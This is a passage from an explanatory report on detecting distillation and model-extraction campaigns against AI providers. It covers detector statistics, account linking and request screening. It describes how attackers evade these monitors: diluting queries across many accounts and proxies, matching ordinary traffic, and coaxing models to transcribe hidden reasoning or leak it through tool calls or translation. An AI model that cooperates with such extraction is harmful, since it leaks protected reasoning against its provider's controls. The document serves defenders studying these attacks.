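Liu, Guo and Dong built fourteen test cases, each pairing queries from an extraction attack with ordinary queries. The attack queries included medical questions, reading-comprehension questions inside a fixed template, text derived from Wikipedia, and random words. The ordinary queries included medical chats, film reviews and news items. For each case, they made windows of 1,500 queries and varied the share that came from the attacker. They also adapted older detectors to the same embeddings and windows.

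| Detector | Harmless windows flagged | Attacker supplies 5% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far each prompt lies from the centre of the harmless embeddings, allowing for their spread, and averages the results. It beat MMD at the lowest attack share but also flagged one harmless window in seven, which would give a security team on a busy service too many false alarms to handle. MMD is fast enough to use, since a full run, including embedding and calibration, took about 1.3 seconds per window.

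At a 5% share, MMD caught every window when the attack queries used the fixed template. It caught only 4% when the attacker sent Wikipedia sentences to a service whose ordinary queries came from SQuAD or BoolQ, two collections of questions about Wikipedia passages. At a 10% share, it still missed 39% of the windows in the SQuAD case and 49% in the BoolQ case. When the attacker sent random words to the same two services, the detection rates at a 5% share were 86% and 91%. MMD works better the more the attack queries differ from the harmless traffic. Most of the fourteen cases make that difference easier to detect than it would be on a real service, because their ordinary traffic is a single kind of text, such as film reviews, whereas a general chatbot receives almost every kind.

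PRADA worked poorly when moved from images to text. Its original form flagged 51.6% of harmless users' streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams, so its alerts did not help identify attackers. SEAT's original protocol did no better, flagging 14.3% and 15.0%. One reason is that the older detectors were designed for attacks that push their scores in one direction. On text, an attacker's queries can be either more or less similar to one another than honest users' queries are. The adapted versions in the table raise an alert when the score is unusually high or low, which increased PRADA's average detection rate by 30 percentage points and SEAT's by 44.

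### Dilution, window size and the reference pool

A little algebra explains why small attack shares are so hard to find. Call the distribution of harmless prompts P_b and that of attack prompts P_a. If the attacker supplies a fraction ρ of the window, the window's distribution is (1 − ρ)P_b + ρP_a, which differs from P_b by ρ(P_a − P_b). MMD² is a squared distance, so

MMD²(window, harmless) = ρ² × MMD²(attack, harmless)

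At a 5% share, the expected score is 1/400 of the score for pure attack traffic. At 10% it is 1/100, and at 25% it is 1/16.

The chance variation in the score is roughly inversely proportional to the window size, n. Detection therefore depends on ρ²n, so if an attacker halves their share, ρ, the defender needs a window four times as large. In tests on five of the fourteen cases, increasing the window from 100 to 1,500 queries raised the detection rate from 1.2% to 74.4% at a 5% share, and from 4.8% to 93.6% at a 10% share. The false positive rate never exceeded 1.2%.

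A larger window can reveal a campaign that makes up a smaller share of traffic, but this assumes that harmless traffic doesn't change. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day (an invented figure), including the Alibaba campaign's 640,000. The attack share is then 0.64%, and matching the ρ²n of a 1,500-query window with a 5% share would take about 92,000 prompts, which arrive in under a minute and a half. But by the same algebra, a new topic that grows to 1% of honest prompts, say during exam week, raises the score more than the attack does if it is equally unlike the usual traffic. On a large general service, this drift will probably limit detection long before chance variation does. A provider can instead raise ρ by grouping accounts that it suspects belong together and testing each group separately.

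Lowering the threshold also catches more diluted attacks. On the same five cases, moving it from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, but also raised the false positive rate from 0.0% to 1.6%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how harmful false alerts are. The choice of encoder matters about as much, with detection at a 5% share ranging from 52.0% to 72.1% across five encoders and all fourteen cases.

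The reference pool is a more serious weakness. If a campaign is already running when the provider collects its "harmless" prompts, some attack queries will end up in the pool. Liu, Guo and Dong deliberately added attack queries to the pool, recalculated the threshold and tested again.

| Attack share of the pool | Attack share of the window | Difference | Windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5 points | 59.7% |
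| 5% | 0% | 5 points | 62.7% |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 57.4% |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 62.6% |
| 0% | 10% | 10 points | 90.0% |
| 10% | 0% | 10 points | 93.9% |
| 5% | 5% | None | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10% | None | 0.0% |

The share of windows flagged depends almost entirely on the difference between the window's and the pool's shares of attack queries. This is expected because, if attack queries make up a fraction ρ of the window and c of the pool, the score is proportional to (ρ − c)², which is the same whichever share is larger. So a provider whose pool is 5% attack queries will flag most of its honest windows and pass nearly all windows that are 5% attack queries. Even 1% contamination of the pool cut detection of windows with 5% attack queries from 59.7% to 31.0%.

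The provider can start the pool with prompts from customers it trusts. But a fixed pool becomes less representative as harmless traffic changes, and each update gives a slow attacker another chance to get queries into the pool. Heavy contamination would cause a noticeable surge in alerts, but 1% contamination left the false positive rate unchanged at 1.1%, so the provider could not detect it that way.

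Attackers can also choose their queries to avoid the test. Liu, Guo and Dong tried this against a film-review classifier, using two methods that favoured queries close to the harmless traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one method and to 78% with the other. At shares of 10% and above, MMD still caught every window. The disguise also reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copy from 76.4% to about 67%. These results are encouraging, but they cover one attack on one narrow task, and the team notes that a stronger attacker might paraphrase queries or search a much larger collection for suitable ones.

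### Attackers who use ordinary prompts

In October, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put MMD, SEAT and PRADA to a harder test. The researchers again included Liu and Dong. They compared two ways of obtaining 1,000 prompts. One attacker drew them from a fixed pool, 80% of it real prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and the rest from public sets of questions and problems. The other started with three seed questions and added 498 questions built from templates and 499 follow-ups to the model's answers.

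| Detector | Pool prompts flagged | Generated prompts flagged | Harmless windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

These windows contained only attack prompts, so dilution can't explain the misses. MMD detected none of the pool prompts, although it had detected every pure attack window in June.

The test was small, with 50 prompts per window, 20 windows per attack and only four harmless windows. PRADA's 25% is therefore a single false alert, and a detector with no false alerts in four windows could still have a true false positive rate as high as about 50%. Larger windows might have revealed a slight difference between the pool and harmless traffic. But the contrast between 0% and 100% is too large to be due to chance, and it fits the June results, where detection collapsed once the attack text and the ordinary text came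 from the same source.

The limit applies to any detector that uses only the text of queries, however good its encoder. Let A be the distribution of windows that an attacker produces and B the distribution of harmless windows. The *total variation distance*, TV(A, B), is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to any one event. "The detector raises an alert" is such an event, so

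detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(A, B)

If the attacker's prompts follow the same distribution as everyone else's, the right-hand side is zero, and the detector flags attackers as often as it flags honest customers. A near match also limits the detector, because for windows of n independent prompts, TV(A, B) is at most n times the distance for a single prompt. If that distance is 0.0001, no test on a window of 1,500 prompts can have a detection rate more than 15 percentage points above its false positive rate.

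An attacker who wants a general-purpose assistant can easily match ordinary traffic, since large collections of real prompts are public. This is harder for an attacker who wants a narrow skill. If 2% of ordinary prompts exercise that skill, an attacker who copies the ordinary mix gets one useful answer in 50 and must send 50 times as many prompts as one who asks only for that skill. A text-based detector therefore forces the attacker to choose between concentrating on the skill and staying hidden. Such a detector has a good chance of catching campaigns like those Anthropic describes, with tens of thousands of variations on one kind of request.

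The October benchmark also weakens the hope that extraction takes enough queries to give a monitor time to act. Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained student models on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 answers. With pool prompts and plain training on the answers, average accuracy on six tasks was 60.7%, 61.1% and 60.5%. At 10,000 answers, the student's wording was also further from the teacher's, and its output was much more repetitive. These results show that the number of answers taken is a poor measure of how much ability the attacker has gained. They do not show that 100 queries are enough to copy a model, because the student was already capable before the attack, so most of its accuracy was probably there from the start. The training recipe may also have suited small sets better.

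Pool prompts resemble traffic from many customers, while a single customer usually returns to the same few subjects and asks follow-up questions. These tests don't use that difference, but a provider could, by comparing each account with other single accounts instead of with the service's traffic as a whole. An account that sends 1,000 unrelated prompts might then stand out. A reseller's account would stand out too, however, and an attacker who sends 26 prompts a day from each of 25,000 accounts gives the provider very little to compare. To find that attacker, the provider needs evidence from outside the prompts, such as payment details, timing and shared internet addresses.

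## Campaigns spread over thousands of accounts

An operator with thousands of accounts can make the activity on each one look as unremarkable as an ordinary customer's. The provider has to work out which accounts belong together to detect the campaign. AI companies did this several times in 2026 and published some of their findings, but they gave few dates.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models in separate campaigns. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

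| Company | Exchanges | What its prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, marks for other answers, politically safe rewrites |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. These grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well. A grade can be very short, so a detector that looks only for long outputs could miss this kind of extraction.

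Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A monitor that watched only the older model would have missed that traffic. Anthropic gave no start date for any of the three campaigns, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 13 million answers MiniMax already had when Anthropic noticed.

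In the same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, its family of models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google said it recognised the attack in real time, which could mean an alert after the first thousand prompts or after the first 90,000.

*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports the fullest timeline, which comes from OpenAI. The attackers wanted the hidden reasoning traces of OpenAI's models. They copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, then asked the model in a second conversation to decrypt it and write it out.

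| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1 | First activity, at a low level |
| July 24 and 25 | 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users |
| July 28 | OpenAI fully disrupts the campaign |
| September 30 | OpenAI publishes its account |

The attackers had 27 days between the first activity and the shutdown, but it is unclear how long detection and response each took. Johnson writes that OpenAI first spotted the activity on July 1. If so, OpenAI detected it almost immediately and took nearly four weeks to respond. OpenAI wrote only that the "earliest observed activity" fell in the first week of July. That would also be true if an analyst noticed the surge on July 24 and then traced the pattern back through the logs, in which case detection took more than three weeks and the response about four days. OpenAI's logs, kept for 30 days by default, would have gone back just far enough for such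 a search.

Johnson also reports that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28. If that is the number active at the time, the campaign had almost quadrupled in three days, and a few more days of delay would have done much more harm. If it includes everyone who had matched the pattern since July 1, growth could have been much slower.

On September 10, Anthropic published a second set of cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It accused seven Chinese labs of distillation attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). A summary from the Chinese financial site 金融界, *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), gives figures for two of them. Moonshot made more than 23 million exchanges between May and July through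 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and DeepSeek made more than 12.1 million in 14 days of July.

Anthropic's explanation of the Moonshot traffic suggests that extraction is hard to detect from the text of prompts. Anthropic said that Moonshot had been forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude while the customers believed that Moonshot's Kimi model was answering them. DeepSeek reportedly did much the same. Real people wrote those prompts for their own purposes, so the prompts probably resemble ordinary traffic at least as closely as the public chatbot conversations that the MMD test failed to flag.

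### Why limits on single accounts don't help

Dividing exchanges by accounts shows how little each account had to do.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,152 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 5,380 | 4,275 |
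| OpenAI's case, July 24 and 25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

An average of 4,275 exchanges per account over three months comes to about 46 a day. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 requests a day, Moonshot's 5,380 accounts could still have sent 538,000 a day, more than twice the campaign's average of 250,000. The cap would instead have hurt honest programmers, because an AI agent can easily make hundreds of requests while working on one piece of software.

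These are averages, and some accounts were much busier. Moonshot's earlier campaign used hundreds of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 each. A limit might have caught the busiest of those accounts, but an operator can respond by opening more, as Moonshot evidently could.

Pooling all the traffic doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI's attackers sent about 8,000 matching prompts a day at the July peak. On a service with 100 million requests a day (an invented figure), that is 0.008% of the traffic, and an average window of 1,500 prompts would contain 0.12 of them. About eight windows in nine would contain none at all. The MMD test's sensitivity depends on the square of the attack share times the window size, so matching its performance on a 5% share would take

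1,500 × (0.05 / 0.00008)² ≈ 586 million prompts

or almost six days of traffic. Ordinary changes in what customers ask about would swamp the signal long before that.

OpenAI could count 4,000 users who had sent only about four prompts each, because their requests matched what it called a "relevant extraction pattern". Hardly any honest customer pastes encrypted reasoning from another conversation and asks for a transcript, so even one such prompt is good evidence of an attack. A request for careful data analysis is not, so for ordinary distillation prompts like this the provider has to group the accounts first. If a group consists mostly of attacking accounts, close to 100% of its prompts belong to the attack, and a single window of 1,500 prompts may be enough to detect it.

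### The resellers in between

Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Labs there buy it from proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access through them. A joint advisory from three US agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), describes this grey market. The proxies, known as "transfer stations", get around the geographic restrictions and make the traffic hard to trace.

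Requests can also travel through cloud platforms and through aggregators, companies that offer many developers' models at one address. According to the agencies, aggregators automatically obscure data that would identify the user. The labs' software switches to another route when a provider blocks one, and it checks the quality of the answers for signs that the provider is tampering with them. Its operators may notice a ban or a countermeasure within minutes.

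Anthropic calls the proxies' networks "hydra clusters". One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. Replacements for banned accounts appeared within hours, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy.

The same network mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which makes the attack harder to detect and trace. If one prompt in ten comes from a lab and the proxy assigns requests to accounts at random, attack traffic makes up only about 10% of each account's requests, and no account belongs to the lab. Even after finding the network, the provider has identified only the proxy. A programmer in Shanghai who pays a transfer station for help with a website breaks Anthropic's access rules but isn't distilling anything. To find the lab, an analyst has to sort the network's requests by content and timing.

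### How account linking works

*Account linking* means inferring that one operator runs several accounts. The signals Anthropic has said it used in February include shared payment methods, identical patterns of use, coordinated timing, and IP addresses. The usual way to combine such signals comes from fraud detection, though a provider's system will differ in its details.

1. For each account, the system collects the payment card, billing address, IP addresses, e-mail domain, sign-up time and type of client software.
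2. It looks for accounts with values in common. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one, so the system keeps a list of the accounts behind each card or address and compares only accounts on the same list.
3. It compares the times at which accounts send requests.
4. It compares prompts across accounts, using embeddings or shingles to find variations on one template.
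5. It draws a graph, in which every account is a point and every sufficiently strong match is a line between two points.
6. It divides the graph into clusters and scores each cluster's combined traffic as though a single customer had sent it.

Timing can reveal the program that distributes an operator's requests. Anthropic saw synchronised traffic across DeepSeek's accounts and took it as a sign of *load balancing*, which means spreading work evenly so that no account gets overloaded. Very even traffic is suspicious because independent customers' request counts vary. If 20 independent customers each averaged about 100 requests an hour, sent at random moments, their hourly counts would have a standard deviation of about √100 = 10. Real customers vary more because people work in bursts. Twenty accounts that all stay between 98 and 102 requests an hour for a whole day almost certainly share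 one dispatcher.

An operator who is only collecting training data can easily break this pattern by adding random delays. One who forwards live customers' requests can't delay them as much, because the customers are waiting for answers. The forwarded prompts that are hardest to recognise by their text may therefore be easier to link by their timing.

The timing of new activity after a ban can also link accounts. If a provider closes 50 accounts at noon and 50 new ones are sending the same mix of requests by three o'clock, the new accounts are probably replacements for the banned ones.

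In a small example, accounts A and B share a payment card, B and C signed up within the same minute from the same small network, and C and D send near-identical prompts. The system links each pair in the graph, which puts all four accounts in one cluster even though A and D have nothing directly in common. Account E has used the same popular VPN as A, but the system ignores this link as too weak because the VPN routes many people's traffic through shared addresses.

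Following chains of links can also group unrelated accounts together. If one mistaken link joins a cluster of 500 fraudulent accounts to a cluster of 500 honest ones, a system that follows every link will treat all 1,000 as belonging to a single operator. One remedy is to look for groups with many links inside them and few leading out, so that one mistaken link can't merge two groups. Another is to require at least two different kinds of evidence for every link. Both remedies miss some real links, especially to accounts the operator has used only a few times.

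### Coincidences among a million accounts

Two accounts can match on several points and still have nothing to do with each other. Suppose, with invented odds, that 1 in 1,000 unrelated pairs share a network, 1 in 500 signed up on the same day, and 1 in 10,000 have the same billing postcode. If the three are independent, the chance that an unrelated pair matches on all of them is

1 / (1,000 × 500 × 10,000) = 1 in 5 billion

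Among a million accounts, chance alone will produce about 100 pairs with a triple match, so finding one such pair doesn't prove that the two accounts are linked. A million accounts form 1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 pairs, or about 500 billion, and about one pair in 5 billion matches by chance. With ten million accounts there would be about 10,000 chance matches, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts.

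Linking accounts is much more reliable against the huge networks in Anthropic's disclosures than against a small, careful operator, because the share of false matches depends on how many real pairs there are. A fraudulent network of 1,000 accounts contains 499,500 pairs. If all of them show the triple match, real matches outnumber the 100 coincidental ones by about 5,000 to 1. An operator with ten accounts has only 45 pairs, so even if all of them match, 100 of the 145 matches, or 69%, are false.

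Chance matches also rarely link more than two accounts. Under the same assumptions, the expected number of three-account chains, in which one account matches two others, is about 0.02 among the million accounts. A cluster of 20 accounts is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance.

The calculation assumes that accounts match on each attribute independently, which is often false in practice. If a lecturer asks a class of 300 to open accounts during a seminar, that creates 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs with the same network, the same sign-up day and quite possibly the same postcode, when the calculation predicted 100 such pairs across the entire service. The pairs also form one dense cluster, as a fraudulent network's would. An analyst should therefore ask both how rare each match is and whether an ordinary circumstance could have produced all of them together.

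OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* gives an example of suitably cautious reasoning from an investigation of covert influence operations on the social network X. Accounts from two suspected clusters had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. The investigators then checked every account that had quoted it. All of them appeared inauthentic, with creation dates in late 2025 and few or no followers. The investigators concluded only that the accounts were likely part of one operation.

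### Honest accounts that look linked

The lecturer's class is one case of a shared network. Offices and universities send many people's traffic through a few addresses, and mobile operators put large numbers of phones behind one address. Anthropic also listed educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations among the routes attackers most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. It has tightened verification for all three, but a real class and a fake one can look very similar in the sign-up data.

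Legitimate resellers create payment links between accounts. If an agency opens accounts for 200 clients and pays for them all with one card, the card shows that the accounts have a single buyer, but not whether the clients are working together. The same is true when an employer pays for its staff's accounts.

Popular prompt templates are a third source of error. A free coding tool might put the same 400 words of instructions before every request, making thousands of unrelated users appear to be sending variations on one text. The system can reduce this error by giving common values less weight, for example by weighting each match by log₂(N/n), where N is the number of accounts on the service and n is the number that share the value. Among a million accounts, a template found in 40,000 gets a weight of 4.6, while a template found in 20 gets 15.6. Removing known templates before comparing the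 remaining text also helps. A campaign operator who knows about the weighting can put their own prompts inside a popular template, but the content they add would still repeat.

Mistakes do more harm now that providers have begun to ban whole clusters. OpenAI described its enforcement in a November post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese outlet's account of that post, reports that OpenAI removes entire account networks at once, closing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, with a marked rise over the summer. Closing a network all at once makes sense when the operator would otherwise replace its accounts one by one and learn from each loss. But if OpenAI closes 20,000 accounts in a week and only 1% of them were linked to a network by mistake, 200 honest customers lose access that week.

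### What heavy use can add

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three signs that a provider can look for without linking any accounts.

The first is the ratio of a subscription's usage to its allowance. A monthly plan provides a usage allowance at a fixed price, and most subscribers use only part of that allowance. The agencies report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. Several people may well be sharing a subscription that runs close to its limit day and night.

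They also advise providers to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. An honest customer usually tries a few things first, whereas a proxy that has just lost an account already has a queue of requests to send through the replacement. The last sign is throughput on the scale of a large business, which stands out most on an individual's account.

All three signs would help against operators who use a modest number of accounts heavily. They are nearly useless against 25,000 accounts that each send 26 requests a day. Some honest customers will also show them, such as a programmer who buys a subscription for one deadline and leaves several agents running overnight. The signs probably work best for choosing which accounts to examine first, with linking used to decide whether a heavy user belongs to a larger campaign.

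When a campaign is divided among several providers, the agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see. This is more a matter of information sharing than of detection.

### How good the attributions are

A provider can more easily establish that 5,000 accounts have one operator than identify that operator. It already holds the data needed to link the accounts to each other. To identify the operator, it needs something that connects the accounts to a particular company, and if a proxy opened them, the billing records lead only to the proxy.

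Anthropic wrote that it had attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence. It traced DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical details sent with a prompt. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Matching an account to a specific employee is strong evidence if the match is as Anthropic describes it. The timing would prove little alone, since AI companies release models often. The announcement contains none of the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check the matches.

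OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for this attribution and told him it would share nothing more "for security reasons". That is reasonable, because revealing the signals that gave the operators away would help them avoid detection next time. But withholding the evidence also prevents anyone outside OpenAI from catching an error.

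Both companies have a policy interest in having their attributions believed. Anthropic argued in the same announcement that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports, which it already supported. OpenAI has called on Congress to legislate and to tighten export controls, according to 新智元. These interests don't make the attributions false, but they are a reason to want independent confirmation.

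In April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote in a memo quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". The three agencies' advisory in September named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies date the activity back to at least late 2024 and judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. How much this adds to the AI companies' findings depends on whether the agencies had their own sources or relied mainly on those findings.

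The advisory says DeepSeek distilled several models "between late 2024 and mid-2025", including Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic released that model only at the end of September 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. The advisory also says Moonshot distilled gpt-oss-20b, which would not require fraudulent accounts because OpenAI has published the model's weights for anyone to download. These oddities are a reason for caution about the advisory's more specific claims, but they don't undermine its general finding, which several companies reached from their own traffic.

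China's embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. The denial doesn't address the specific accounts and dates, and it is no easier to check than an attribution without published evidence.

### Whether distillation is an attack

Other critics accept that the distillation happened but object to companies calling it intellectual property theft, as Google does. AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, and these critics find it hard to sympathise when someone trains on the models' output. The Decoder reported Google's complaint with the aside "yes, you read that right", and Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* made the same point during the first dispute over DeepSeek.

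The charge of hypocrisy is somewhat persuasive against the word "theft", but less so against "fraudulent", because opening thousands of accounts under false identities is deceptive however the answers are used. Still, a distiller who pays for answers and stores them hasn't broken into anything. OpenAI's July case is closer to an ordinary computer attack because the operators exploited a flaw to obtain reasoning that OpenAI had hidden, though OpenAI specified that they had not broken its encryption or entered a database.

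A customer who uses Claude's answers to train a small model to sort its own email may produce the same repetitive traffic as a lab building a rival model. Whether an alert on that customer counts as a success or a false positive depends on the provider's terms of service. The provider must therefore decide which kinds of training it wants to stop before anyone can calculate a detection rate.

### Campaigns that nobody found

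The published cases include only campaigns that providers detected, so they probably over-represent operators who shared payment cards or reused templates. They can't show how common more careful operators are, but they do suggest that some extraction went on for a long time. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to late 2024, and Engadget reported during the first DeepSeek dispute that OpenAI and Microsoft were already banning accounts they suspected of distillation. Yet by Anthropic's count, DeepSeek made 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in two weeks in July 2026.

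That is about 80 times the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. DeepSeek may have increased its efforts enormously, or Anthropic may have become much better at finding DeepSeek's accounts. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the two have opposite implications for how well the defence is working.

A provider can roughly estimate how many campaigns it misses by comparing two detection methods. Suppose it finds 40 campaigns through shared payment details and 30 through similar prompts, with 20 on both lists. The prompt method found 20 of the payment method's 40, which suggests that it catches about half of all campaigns. If its 30 are about half, the total is about 60. The two methods together found 50, so about ten were missed. This estimate assumes that the methods fail independently, which they probably don't. An operator careful enough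 to use separate cards is likely to vary the prompts too, so the true number missed is probably higher than ten.

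## Screening each request while it is served

Linking accounts can take days, and the attacker collects answers in the meantime. A classifier that checks each request as it arrives can block it in under a second. It doesn't need to compare the request with any other, so spreading a campaign over 25,000 accounts doesn't hide the requests from it. But it can't stop attacks that aren't visible in a single exchange, which include much of distillation.

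### What one request can reveal

A request is stronger evidence of distillation when honest customers rarely send similar ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller. If 15% of distillers' requests and 10% of honest ones ask for step-by-step reasoning, a request that does so has a 0.15% chance of coming from a distiller, barely more than the 0.1% for requests overall. Suppose also that 1% of distillers' requests, but one honest request in a million, ask the model to transcribe encrypted reasoning from another conversation. Such a request has a 91% chance of coming from a distiller.

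Attempts to extract hidden reasoning are therefore the best target for a request-level classifier. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, ranks the extraction of reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. The attempts take many forms. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's report for a Chinese financial news site, mentions requests that Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags.

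Other requests are more ambiguous. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This produces a plausible new trace rather than revealing the real one. A maths teacher might ask for the same thing. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* lists three warning signs that OpenAI looks for: users scoring the model's responses, trying to extract its reasoning, and generating large amounts of synthetic data. A shop that has a model grade its own chatbot's replies also shows the first sign. The third appears only over many requests.

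An ordinary question doesn't reveal whether it is part of a model extraction attack. Even when a lab forwards a question from its own customers, the question becomes part of an extraction only if the lab trains on the answer, which happens on the lab's machines. Attackers can also split a revealing request into harmless parts. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that judging prompts in isolation misses harmful requests spread across several sessions.

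### Three ways for reasoning to get out

An attacker can extract a model's reasoning most directly through the answer, by getting the model to repeat it. Reasoning can also leak through a *tool call*, in which the model requests an action from a program, such as a web search, and supplies the values the program needs. An attacker can define a tool with a field called "notes" and get the model to fill it with reasoning. This text never appears in the answer, so OpenAI's classifiers also check the values in tool calls.

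The third way uses the encrypted reasoning that providers give to customers. A customer's program usually resends the whole conversation with each request, and the model works better if its earlier reasoning is included. Providers therefore send the program that reasoning in a form only their own systems can read. In the campaign against OpenAI that began in July, the attackers had the model write out this reasoning in a new conversation.

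Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* describes a defence that works without recognising an attack. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, and the API checks two things when a block is sent back.

1. The current model must be allowed to read the block. Claude Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 can't read blocks from Fable 5.1. This prevents an attacker from taking a new model's reasoning to an older model that is easier to persuade.
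2. Nothing before the block may have changed, including the instructions, the list of tools and the earlier messages. If anything has, that block and all later ones become invalid. The API then either rejects the request or drops the blocks, whichever the developer has chosen.

The first check applies to every account, but the second is the default only for accounts created since August 31, 2026. This has probably made older accounts more valuable to the proxy services. OpenAI introduced similar restrictions with GPT-6.2.

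### Before, during or after the answer

A provider can run a classifier at several points, and a later check has more evidence but less chance to prevent harm. In an invented example, a model writes a 2,000-token answer at 50 tokens a second, which takes 40 seconds. Hidden reasoning starts to leak at token 500, and a classifier needs 100 tokens of it to recognise the leak.

| When the classifier runs | Added wait | What it reads | Leaked tokens the attacker gets |
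|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.3 seconds | The request | None, if the request looks suspicious |
| During, sending tokens at once | None | The request and the answer so far | 100 |
| During, holding back 100 tokens | 2 seconds | The request and the answer so far | None |
| After the answer, before sending it | 40 seconds | The whole exchange | None |
| After sending the answer | None | The whole exchange | 1,500 |

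Checking the request first can save money, because the provider doesn't generate answers to requests it blocks. But the classifier has to predict from the request alone whether the model's answer would leak anything. Checking the answer as it is generated can detect the leak itself, but requires processing every answer as well as every request. Holding back a complete answer for 40 seconds would annoy most customers, though it might be acceptable for overnight jobs.

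A check after delivery costs the least per exchange because it can wait until machines are idle. It can't recover the 1,500 tokens, but it can raise an alert on the account before the next request. That alert is much more useful against distillation, which takes thousands of answers, than against a request for help with a weapon, where a single answer may do most of the harm.

The provider also has the original reasoning, which makes leaks easier to detect. It could compare the answer with the reasoning trace using shingles (short overlapping sequences of words) and stop the answer if too many match. Translation would defeat this check because the two languages share few words, but embeddings from a multilingual encoder would still be similar. A legitimate answer also resembles the reasoning that led to it, so the classifier has to distinguish copying from summarizing.

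### Two-stage screening

A classifier good enough to make these distinctions may be a large model itself, and running it on every exchange is expensive. Two-stage screening reduces the cost by running a cheap check on all traffic and passing only the suspicious part to the better classifier. If the cheap check costs c1 per request, the better one costs c2, and the first stage passes on a fraction p, the average cost is

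c1 + p·c2

Suppose the first stage uses 1% of the compute needed to serve a request, the second uses 30%, and the first passes on 2% of requests. Screening then uses 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.6% on average, compared with 30% for running the second classifier on every request. Only the 2% have to wait for the slower check.

False positives also fall, because a request must fail both checks before the service blocks it. Suppose the first stage flags 98% of attacks and 2% of harmless requests, and the second stage blocks 95% of the attacks and 4% of the harmless requests that reach it. The combined false positive rate is 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.08%, and the combined detection rate is 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%.

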